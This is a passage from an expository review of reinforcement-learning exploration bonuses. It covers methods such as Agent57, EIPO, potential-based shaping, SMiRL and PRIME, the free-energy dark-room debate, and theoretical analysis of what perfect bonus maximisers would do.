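If the task policy would choose an action half the time and the exploring policy chose it 1% of the time, the action is given a weight of 50, the ratio of the two probabilities, so a few rare actions can dominate training. Schäfer and colleagues found that these ratios were unstable, which seemed to coincide with sudden drops in performance. Penalizing differences between the two policies made training steadier, but presumably also limits how freely the exploring policy can explore.

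With separate policies for exploring and for the task, the choice of bonus weight mattered less. In some of the harder tasks, the task policies reached high scores in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents. In one small DeepSea task, the task policy succeeded even when the exploring policy trained on the bonus alone and never scored well.

The Hallway results were mixed. Most of the ordinary agents, and some with separate policies, reached the goal and then stepped back and forth between it and the cell to its left. In the shortest corridor, where an episode lasts 20 steps, ten moves to the right, one reward and ten steps of going back and forth give 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. That is exactly the average score of the A2C agents with a count-based bonus. With separate policies and the same bonus, the average was 0.84. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the small cost of staying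 put keeps agents from discovering the larger reward for waiting at the goal. If so, the obstacle is that cost rather than the bonus, and separating the policies doesn't remove it.

### Agent57: choosing among many weights

A designer who doesn't know the right weight can train policies with many different weights and see which scores best. Never Give Up already trained 32 such policies, but it gave each an equal share of the experience. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the experience using a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options and learns how well each one works by trying it.

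Each of Agent57's 32 policies has its own β and discount factor. At the start of each episode, the bandit picks one policy to play the whole episode. The bandit records only the task reward, so collecting bonus does not raise a policy's estimate. It favours policies that scored well in the last 160 episodes or that it has rarely tried. During training, it also picks at random half the time, so each policy plays at least 1/64 of the episodes on average. The random picks matter because a policy that scores poorly can still make discoveries that help the other policies, and the bandit does not measure that help.

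The agent also uses separate networks to estimate future task reward and future bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show why in a room of 15 by 15 cells, where picking up a coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy with β at 0 should go straight to the coin, while one with a large β should visit all the other cells and avoid the coin, because ending the episode would cut off its bonus. When one network had to learn both behaviours, the policy with β at 0 did worse as the largest β in the family increased. With two networks, it was far more reliable.

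Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 51 of the 57 standard Atari games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in the last, Skiing. Never Give Up had also passed it in 51. The bonus doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers gave an agent with no bonus a bandit that chose only among discount factors, the number of games above the benchmark rose from 52 to 54.

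The method also needs a lot of data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 scored 364 points in Bank Heist after 1 billion frames and 17,274 after 90 billion. A later agent, MEME, scored 15,563 after 200 million frames.

### Limiting what the bonus may cost

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets an agent pursue the bonus only if it gives up no task reward. Formally, the policy has to maximise the sum of task reward and bonus, subject to the condition that

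task return of this policy = highest possible task return

Nobody knows the highest possible return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return for comparison. The first policy then maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training. It rises when the first policy earns less task reward than the second, and falls when it earns more.

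In the example, α starts at 0, and the first policy prefers the pixel's bonus of 0.25 to the loop's task reward of 0.1. If the second policy has learned the loop, the first earns 0.1 less task reward per step, so α rises. Once α exceeds 1.5, the loop is worth more than 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the first policy returns to it. This is the same threshold as before, since multiplying the task reward by 2.5 has the same effect as multiplying the bonus by 0.4.

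If neither policy has found the loop, EIPO measures no shortfall in task reward, so α does not rise. This helps when the bonus leads the agent to new places, but if the bonus comes from noise, the agent could stay at the pixel indefinitely.

On the small map with the red dots, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off when the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO agents earned more task reward than agents with plain RND or no bonus.

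Chen and colleagues then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. They estimated the probability that each method outscores an agent trained on the task reward alone. It was 0.49 for RND, no better than chance, and 0.65 for EIPO with the same bonus (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version of RND whose bonus weight fell during training. In the games where RND helps, EIPO did about as well as RND, so it doesn't seem to have improved in easy games by doing worse in hard ones.

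A variant that kept two policies similar but left out the condition on task return was no better than RND with rescaled task rewards, which suggests that the gains came from the condition. The gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with the bonus from ICM, perhaps because the settings for adjusting α depend on the bonus.

### Bonuses that add up to zero

All these methods control how much the bonus counts. Potential-based shaping instead gives the added reward a form that can't change which policy is best, whatever its size. A designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

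F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

at every step. Suppose Φ is 5 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed, and γ is 0.99. Opening the door earns 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Closing it again costs 5, which is worth 4.95 after one step of discounting, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Over an episode of N steps, all the terms in between cancel, and the discounted total is

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

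If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the added reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount, because that amount depends only on the first state, which the agent can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in tasks that never end or that end in one fixed state. Later researchers extended the result to other episodes by setting the final potential to zero.

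This guarantee doesn't cover ordinary novelty bonuses, because they depend on what the agent has seen before, while a fixed potential gives a state the same value on every visit. No fixed potential could produce a count-based bonus, for example. Without discounting, the rewards from a potential sum to zero around a loop, but a count-based bonus is positive on every lap.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history. Its method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), converts a bonus into a potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, in effect, the agent collects the bonus as usual and loses all of it at the last step of the episode.

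Suppose the agent watches the pixel for 100 steps and collects 25 in bonus. Without discounting, it then receives a penalty of 25 on the last step. After 40 steps, it has collected 10, so the bonus and penalty over the rest of the episode will add up to −10 whatever it does next, because the penalty will also cancel any further bonus it collects. Only the task reward can therefore make one action better than another. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to be about 43, because it comes later than the bonus it cancels and is discounted more.

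The argument requires that later actions can't change a bonus the agent has already received. Most bonuses for novelty or surprise meet this condition. Forbes and colleagues say that most empowerment bonuses don't, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The researchers tested PBIM in a MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, and in Cliff Walking, another grid world. PBIM kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Their longer paper introduces a broader family of conversions, some of which outperformed both PBIM and the original bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats what the agent has learned so far as part of the state, so that a potential can depend on it.

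### How fast the agent learns

Forbes and colleagues claim only that an agent can't exploit the converted bonus once it has converged on an optimal policy. Their guarantee doesn't cover how long convergence will take, and until then the agent may still spend much of its time at the pixel.

PBIM may even depend on the agent failing to predict the final penalty. In a maze with one distant goal, the bonus and the penalty cancel in every episode, so all policies that miss the goal have the same return, and an agent that could predict the penalty accurately would have no incentive to explore. The bonus probably helps because an agent learns about nearby rewards sooner than about a penalty hundreds of steps away, but until it learns about the penalty, noise can attract it too.

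The penalty could also make learning harder. Its size depends on everything the agent collected during the episode, which the last observation may not show. A penalty of 43 that varies between episodes could easily obscure a task reward of 1.

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that ordinary potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. A potential close to the true values helps the agent learn faster, as Ng, Harada and Russell found in a grid world. A misleading potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent has more to unlearn before it finds that policy.

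## Agents that minimise surprise and the dark-room problem

An agent that gets a bonus for surprise may never leave a TV showing random static. If it instead gets a bonus for predictable observations, it has a reason to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated this dark-room problem for years, because one influential theory holds that brains work to minimise surprise.

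### The argument

The free-energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things stay alive by avoiding surprising states. A state's "surprise" here means its surprisal, −log p, where p is the state's probability under the creature's own model of the world. For a fish, being on dry land has a high surprisal. Creatures can't calculate surprisal exactly, so according to the theory they minimise free energy, which they can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprisal. They can lower free energy by changing their predictions or by acting to make those predictions come true. Predictive processing, a related family of theories, holds that the mind's main aim is to minimise prediction error.

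The argument against such theories has four steps:

1. Suppose a creature acts only to minimise its long-run surprise.
2. In a dark, silent room almost nothing changes, so a creature that stays there soon predicts its observations almost perfectly.
3. A creature that can reach such a room should therefore go there and stay.
4. People and most animals do nothing of the kind, so they can't be acting only to minimise surprise.

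Hunger doesn't obviously solve the dark-room problem. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the room could predict their hunger perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The theory has to explain why minimising prediction error would make a person get up and eat.

### Surprise relative to a model

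*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston rejects the second step of the dark-room argument. An unchanging room has low entropy, but surprisal also depends on what the creature expects. A creature whose model predicts food, warmth and movement will find the dark room surprising and leave.

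Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1/64 at any moment, so each moment in the dark has a surprisal of 6 bits. A lit world that switches at random between eight equally likely scenes has a surprisal of about 3 bits per moment if the model divides the remaining probability equally among those scenes. The creature is therefore less surprised in the changing world than in the dark.

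This works only if the expectation resists evidence. A creature that learns from experience will assign a higher probability to darkness the longer it sits in the dark room, and its surprisal will fall towards zero. Friston answers that evolution supplies prior beliefs that define what is surprising. Some animals evolved to live in caves, so their models predict darkness. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They give aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of innate expectations.

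Thornton still objects that the theory is true by definition if a creature may have any model at all, and predicts very stupid behaviour if it has none. He imagines robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. A patch of pink appears in the picture. A robot that expects pictures to consist of blobs isn't surprised and does nothing. A robot that expects neighbouring pixels to differ wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at. A robot that understands football recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

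Friston replies that only one robot will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. But by that standard the robot that does nothing is a strong candidate. A designer who wanted good recordings would reject it for reasons unrelated to its surprise. Clark raises a similar difficulty, which is that someone has to specify the job and the period to average over before the comparison means anything. Friston answers that the job is to keep free energy low over time. He accepts that this is tautological and compares it to the tautology in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive.

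### Does the theory fit any behaviour?

Sun and Firestone agree that Friston's reply explains why the creature leaves the room, but they think the same kind of explanation would fit any behaviour, so no behaviour could count against the theory. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, then people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or trivially true.

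They also doubt that the necessary predictions could be unchangeable. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by predicting that they won't drink. Ruling out the second option would require "I drink when I'm thirsty" to be immune to evidence, yet people on a religious fast do give up that prediction.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as adequate blood sugar even in a famine, each with a certain precision, or confidence. Creatures act to fulfil precise predictions and revise imprecise ones in light of evidence. In a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues consider the theory highly testable because, once researchers have specified a creature's body, niche and initial expectations,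 everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the room, so that it meets every bodily expectation. They think people would still leave. They also argue that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so the reply they are answering brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace.

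Pessimistic predictions are even harder for the theory to explain. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, whereas the theory implies that the prediction would lead them to drink more. A defender could say that this prediction is too imprecise to drive action. But without an independent way to measure precision, the theory would again fit either outcome.

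### Expected free energy

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a different way out. A creature that plans ahead has to minimise the free energy it expects in the future, and they argue that this makes it curious: exploring raises prediction error now but lowers it later. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives the quantity to minimise, the expected free energy of a plan, as

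G = −(expected information gain + expected log p(o))

Here p(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's preferences, which serve as a task reward. The information gain is about the states the agent will be in. Some versions add a term for learning how the environment works.

Suppose there are four possible observations and the agent prefers them equally. With logarithms to base 2, the preference term is log₂(1/4) = −2 for every plan. Staying in a familiar dark room gives the agent no information, so G is 2. Visiting a room that offers 0.53 bits of information, as much as the first toss of the factory coin in the earlier example, gives a G of 1.47. The agent chooses the plan with the lower G, so it leaves the dark room.

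It is less clear that the agent leaves because it minimises surprise. If the room stays dark forever and the agent can stay forever, its prediction error is already zero, and nothing it learns outside can lower that error. Exploring reduces long-run surprise only if something will eventually force the agent out, but the formula rewards information whether or not that happens.

Seth and colleagues write in their letter that the terms for seeking information arise naturally and are not "bolted on ad hoc". They cite *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, three of the letter's four authors. But that paper concludes that the more natural extension of free energy into the future has no information-gain term. Expected free energy equals this extension minus the expected information gain, so the term comes from a non-standard definition. Millidge, Tschantz and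 Buckley propose another objective that keeps the information gain and, they say, has a principled derivation.

So expected free energy explains why a curious agent would leave the room, but using it means accepting that minimising surprise isn't enough to make an agent curious. And once the agent has learned all it can about the surrounding rooms, every plan in the example has a G of 2, so the dark room is as good as anywhere else. The agent will then reliably stay out only if its preferences count against darkness. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the problem because humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark. That explanation relies on the same expectations that Sun and Firestone objected to.

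Seth and colleagues also call the free-energy principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis", and say that its value lies in the specific models it generates. Sun and Firestone respond that one can still ask which behaviour the framework explains. They point out that Seth and colleagues never say whether a creature minimises its error over a day or a lifetime, and that a terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip has little future error left to reduce. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds that a long-run answer is no good when a lion is approaching.

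The theory has had limited influence on engineering. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that earlier attempts to use the theory in learning agents largely rederived familiar exploration bonuses, such as information gain, without major practical gains. They propose a method that they say does better.

### SMiRL: a reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that minimise surprise directly. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, and its reward for reaching a state s is

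reward = log p(s)

where p is a simple statistical model of the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. After each step, the agent adds the new state to its record and refits the model. The policy also receives the model's parameters and the number of states recorded, so the reward is a fixed function of what the policy sees. SOFE later used the same device for novelty bonuses.

Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can build a shelter. Suppose four kinds of weather are equally likely outside, so each step there earns the robot about log(1/4) = −1.39. After 20 steps, it moves into a shelter where the view never changes. The first few steps inside earn less than staying outside, because the robot's record doesn't yet contain this view. After seven steps inside, the view makes up 7/27 of the record, and the reward is log(7/27) = −1.35, slightly better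 than outside. After 180 steps inside, the share is 0.9 and the reward is −0.11. A robot that plans far enough ahead will therefore accept some surprise to reach a place with less of it.

The researchers tested SMiRL in what they call unstable environments, where disruptions occur whatever the agent does. In Tetris, new blocks keep arriving and pile up unless the player clears them. With no task reward, SMiRL agents learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying, matching agents trained to avoid death. (SMiRL's reward is never positive, which could favour an early death. But the results count deaths per episode, so episodes evidently continued after a death.) Agents with RND or the prediction-error bonus ICM made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell over time.

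SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs in two Doom scenarios. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it, whereas novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

A designer can also put states in the record before the episode starts. When Berseth and colleagues seeded the record with pictures of Tetris boards in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent built boards like them. Seeding it with eight recordings of walking, 2,048 steps in all, helped a humanoid with a task reward learn to walk faster and fall less. The seed plays the same role as evolved expectations in Friston's reply. But it also supplies the goal, so these results are only weak evidence of what minimising surprise achieves alone.

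In a calm environment, an agent that does nothing keeps seeing the same state. The probability of that state approaches 1, so the reward, which is the logarithm of that probability, approaches its maximum of zero. No other behaviour can earn more, so SMiRL gives the agent no reason to act. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge this and expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games.

Even in unstable environments, SMiRL agents sometimes explored too little to find stable states. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent didn't explore enough to reach a safe room. With an added count-based bonus, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode for much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the agent's gait on a treadmill. The two rewards can work together because the novelty bonus usually depends on everything the agent has seen over its lifetime,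 while SMiRL's record covers only the current episode.

### Agents with both drives

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger et al., 2021) assigns the drives to seek and to minimise surprise to two competing policies that take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy tries to minimise its own surprise. The Explore policy is rewarded for the surprise Control experiences during Control's turn, so it tries to leave Control in a difficult situation. The researchers found it helpful to count only the surprise in the second half of Control's turn, which also gives Control time to recover.

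This should discourage both kinds of trap. If Control settles in a dark room, Explore can gain reward by leading the agent out. If Explore stops at a television, Control can move the agent away before the counting starts, leaving Explore with little reward. But Explore would still be rewarded for finding a noisy place with no quick exit, or a television that the agent carries and cannot switch off.

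*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit, like the one in Agent57, to choose between maximising and minimising surprise. The choice depends on how much control the agent has over the entropy of what it experiences. In simple test environments, the agent behaved like a surprise minimiser where entropy was high and like a surprise maximiser where it was low. It did well at the tasks without any task reward.

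Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching makes the reward change even when the environment doesn't. Their method, PRIME, aims for a single reward:

information gain − λ × noise

The noise is the entropy the next state would still have if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In unfamiliar places, the information gain should outweigh the penalty, so the agent explores. Once it has learned all it can, only the penalty remains, so it avoids noise.

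Furutanpey and Dustdar are partly right to say that the dark-room problem doesn't arise for such an agent, since it has no incentive to keep its observations uniform. A fully explored maze and a familiar dark room both give zero reward if nothing in them is random, so the agent has no reason to choose the room. But with λ at 0.5, the coin-flip pixel gives a reward of −0.5 bits per step once the agent knows it is random. An agent with nothing left to learn would therefore prefer the dark room to any place with noise in it.

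### Should the environment's entropy decide?

Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimisation suits unstable environments and novelty seeking suits calm ones. But an environment's entropy isn't enough to determine which drive is better, because that also depends on the task. If Tetris rewarded players for making as many different patterns of blocks as possible, the blocks would fall just as before, but novelty seeking would be the better drive.

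To measure instability, the researchers compared the entropy of the states that trained agents visited with that of the states a random policy visited. They added the differences for RND and SMiRL and treated a negative sum as a sign of an unstable environment.

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
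| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The sum is near zero in both Carnival and River Raid, for opposite reasons. In Carnival, the novelty seeker raised entropy a great deal and the surprise minimiser lowered it a great deal, as each was trained to do. In River Raid, the novelty seeker ended up with less entropy than the random policy and the surprise minimiser with more, so both failed at their own objectives. A designer also has to train both agents before computing the sum, and by then it would be simpler to check how well they do the task.

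Furutanpey and Dustdar ran a more direct test in two small grid worlds that Hugessen and colleagues had used. In Butterflies, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random, a task that should suit a surprise minimiser. In Maze, the agent has to find the exit, and nothing else moves. They ran each method 15 times. The Maze column shows each run's best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across runs.

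| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL became passive in Maze, as expected. But RND, which only seeks novelty, did well in both environments and caught more butterflies than SMiRL. This counts against choosing the drive by entropy. However, the test used each method's published settings, and tuning might have helped SMiRL. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest that RND succeeded because the noise was roughly the same everywhere. They did not compare PRIME with the methods that switch between drives.

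PRIME's success in Butterflies also had little to do with minimising surprise. Its information term was in practice a count-based bonus, and the count included the number of butterflies still alive, so every catch made familiar positions count as new, much as scoring points did in the method of Choi and colleagues. Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves describe the agent as a novelty seeker in this environment.

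None of the agents without task reward kept succeeding in Maze. PRIME's success rate had fallen from 79% to 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar say their theory predicts this decline once an agent has nothing left to learn. At that point in training, agents trained on the task reward still reached the exit every time in 14 of 15 runs.

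## What an agent would do if it maximised its bonus perfectly

An agent may explore badly because of its training or its bonus. Detachment, for example, is a training fault that a better learner would avoid. A researcher can find faults in the bonus itself by ignoring training and working out which policy would earn the most bonus.

### When one history can stand in for another

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an October 2026 preprint by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, analyses what an agent would do if it perfectly maximised its bonus, for a range of bonuses. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, where a world is one possible way the environment could work. Running a policy produces a history of actions and observations. The paper compares policies by whether the history from one can be used in place of the history from another.

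Suppose one agent opens a locked cabinet while another watches a screen of pixels set by coin flips. The first agent could fake a record of what the second saw by tossing coins, but the second couldn't fake a record of what was in the cabinet.

The error of a fake is the largest difference, across all worlds and events, between the probability the fake gives an event and the event's true probability. It ranges from 0 to 1. One policy covers another if, given enough time to collect data, it can fake every finite stretch of the other's history with an error arbitrarily close to zero. If the second policy doesn't also cover the first, the first strictly dominates it. A policy explores completely if it covers all others.

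### The alarm environment

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes:

- Inspecting reveals immediately whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- Playing turns on a display that shows a digit and a colour. The agent's buttons set the digit, and a coin flip sets the colour.

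After the first step, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On an alarm step, the agent in either mode observes whether the alarm is ringing. The display follows the same known rule in every world, so the agent learns nothing from it.

An agent that has inspected can simulate the history of one that played by copying the alarm observations and tossing coins for the colours. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because however long the alarm has been silent, its history is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any guess about what inspection would have shown is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2.

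### Bonuses that favour the display

The pseudo-count bonus in this example is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen the same observation before. There are only four possible observations, and after inspection the agent sees the same blank one nearly every time, so the bonus fades quickly. Over 100 steps, an agent that inspects can collect at most about 20.4, while one that keeps pressing one of the play buttons collects about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon of 64 steps or more, all the best policies skip inspection.

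A bonus for surprisal favours playing at every discount factor below 1. The random colour has a surprisal of 1 bit at every display step, while a display that is off has none. The alarm is also more surprising to an agent that plays. The agent starts out believing that the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing and a 25% chance of ringing at the first alarm step. That step has an average surprisal of 0.81 bits for a playing agent, but 0.5 bits for one that has inspected, because half the time it already knows that the alarm won't ring. Since the first observation has a surprisal of 2 bits in either mode, the alarm alone would make an agent that maximised surprisal skip inspecting, even if inspecting left the display on.

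Empowerment also favours playing at every discount factor, because controlling the digit is worth 1 bit at each display step and nothing else in the machine responds to the buttons. But this result depends on the choice being permanent. If inspecting left the display on, an agent that maximised empowerment would be indifferent between the two modes.

Viteri and colleagues built other small environments for three objectives that reward varied behaviour. In each, one action reveals an unknown bit and the alternatives reveal nothing. An agent rewarded for visiting states evenly always chose an uninformative random state. An agent rewarded for unpredictable actions and outcomes read the bit a third of the time. An agent rewarded for learning distinguishable skills read it at most half the time.

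### When information gain succeeds and fails

In the alarm example, information gain favours inspection at every discount factor below 1 and over every finite horizon. Three other bonuses for changes in the agent's beliefs also favour inspection, at least with discounting. The Brier bonus adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, another bonus adds up the absolute changes, and the Hellinger bonus adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

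A second example shows how they differ. There are 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. The agent's first action determines whether it sees all four bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. The table shows the total undiscounted bonus.

| Bonus | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
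| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

The slower option gives a larger total under the absolute and Hellinger bonuses, although it reveals strictly less, and this holds for any discount factor of 0.9 or more. Each new bit rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, so the absolute changes in probability add up to 1 every time. Revealing everything at once moves one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, for a total of only 1.88. These bonuses depend on the path the agent's beliefs take, whereas the expected totals for information gain and the Brier bonus depend only on where the beliefs start and end, because the intermediate terms cancel.

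Viteri and colleagues prove that the undiscounted totals of information gain and the Brier bonus increase with every strict improvement in exploration, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a positive probability at the start. Because each world has a positive probability, a small average error limits how large the error can be in any one world. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.16 in any of them.

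Discounting can make an agent that maximises information gain choose a policy that learns less. Suppose one policy learns a bit immediately, while another learns nothing for ten steps and then learns both that bit and a second one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two later bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, which is less than the 1 bit from the first policy, so the agent chooses the first.

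The alarm could ring at infinitely many times, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy there earns exactly 2 bits of information, so an agent has no reason to inspect. After ten silent alarm steps, a playing agent is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, so on average it misses almost nothing. It still fails the criterion, which is based on the worst world, and that could be one where the alarm rings at the eleventh step. A designer who only needs the agent to be right on average might not mind.

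Compression progress, the bonus Schmidhuber proposed, can fail too. Suppose one button reveals an unknown bit, another shows a coin flip, and whichever result comes up first repeats forever. If the compressor has no information about which button is which, swapping them doesn't change the expected bonus of any policy. So in at least one of the two arrangements, some policy with the highest possible bonus presses the useless coin-flip button. Viteri and colleagues leave open whether a compressor given the set of possible worlds would do better.

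### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal was to learn about its world by exploring it completely. The agent suits only deterministic environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned TV forever.

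According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seeking surprise and seeking information are the same goal when all the possible worlds are deterministic. Without noise, any surprise comes from the agent's ignorance of which world it is in.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore replaces surprise with information gain. It proves that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The proof covers any countable set of possible worlds, including the set of all random environments a computer could simulate.

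According to Viteri and colleagues, the 2013 theorem concerns what the agent could still do from the situation it has reached. It therefore doesn't establish what they want, although it seems to, because their criterion starts from the beginning and includes opportunities the agent has already lost. In the example with four bits, an agent that took the slower option can predict everything it could still observe, because nothing more will happen, but it has permanently missed the fourth bit.

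### A score for exploration itself

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds. They list enough finite experiments to approximate everything an agent could do from the start, then measure a policy's eventual error in faking each one. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of these errors, so a policy that explores completely scores 1.

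Such a policy doesn't always exist. If there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, the other stays unknown. The weights then determine which policy scores best.

No general method can calculate the score either. Suppose two worlds differ in a single bit, and a policy runs some computer program one step at a time, reading the bit only if the program halts. The policy scores higher if the program halts than if it never does. An algorithm that could calculate every policy's score could therefore tell whether any program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Restricted versions of the score can be calculated, and Viteri and colleagues tested some of them in 22 small classes of four or eight worlds.

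One study computed the best three-step policy for each objective from the known rules of the worlds, so no agent had to learn anything. It measured each policy's error in imitating the hardest to imitate of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average error over all 128 three-step policies gave a lower error on this test than maximising the Brier bonus in 18 classes, a higher one in two and a tie in two. Minimising the largest error, while earning at least as much Brier bonus as the average-error policy, did better than that policy in 15 classes and worse in six. In 21 of these 22 comparisons, neither policy could fully stand in for the other, so the rankings reflect different compromises.

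One three-step policy from each of six methods also served as a reference. The table shows the number of classes in which each method could fake all six with an error of at most 0.02, first with its own three-step reference policy and then with new four- and five-step policies.

| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
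| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Pseudo-count | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Pseudo-counts did little better than random actions, which fits the theory. The evidence for the two new objectives is weaker, because the Brier bonus did better than both of them at four steps and Viteri and colleagues designed the analysis after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten classes, their objective did worse than the Brier bonus in five classes and better in none. It failed the test of broad benefit they had set in advance.

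The proofs are the stronger part of the work. AI assistants contributed to them throughout, and the paper comes with versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Viteri and colleagues point out that proving something about a formula doesn't show that the formula matches a published method. Their count-based bonus, for example, tallies four labels instead of using a density model of images.

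The examples also show only that a bonus can mislead a perfect maximiser, not how often it does. Viteri and colleagues built them by hand with a known set of possible worlds, which a real robot doesn't have. An agent in training would try both modes of the machine, so its training data could contain evidence that its final policy would never collect.

### When only some knowledge is useful

The criterion treats all knowledge about the world alike. Suppose a warehouse robot has to find a parcel, and every shelf has a serial number unrelated to the parcels. The numbers are fixed but unknown to the robot, so it has to read them all to explore completely. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues that information is a means to reward, not an end, so an agent has to weigh the drawbacks of acquiring it against the benefits. The criterion ignores these drawbacks and sets no deadline.

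A designer can partly correct for this by making the possible worlds differ only in where the parcel is, so that reading serial numbers no longer counts as learning. The designer can also weight the score to favour experiments that matter for the task. But then the designer has to know in advance which facts matter, as when choosing a sensor for empowerment.

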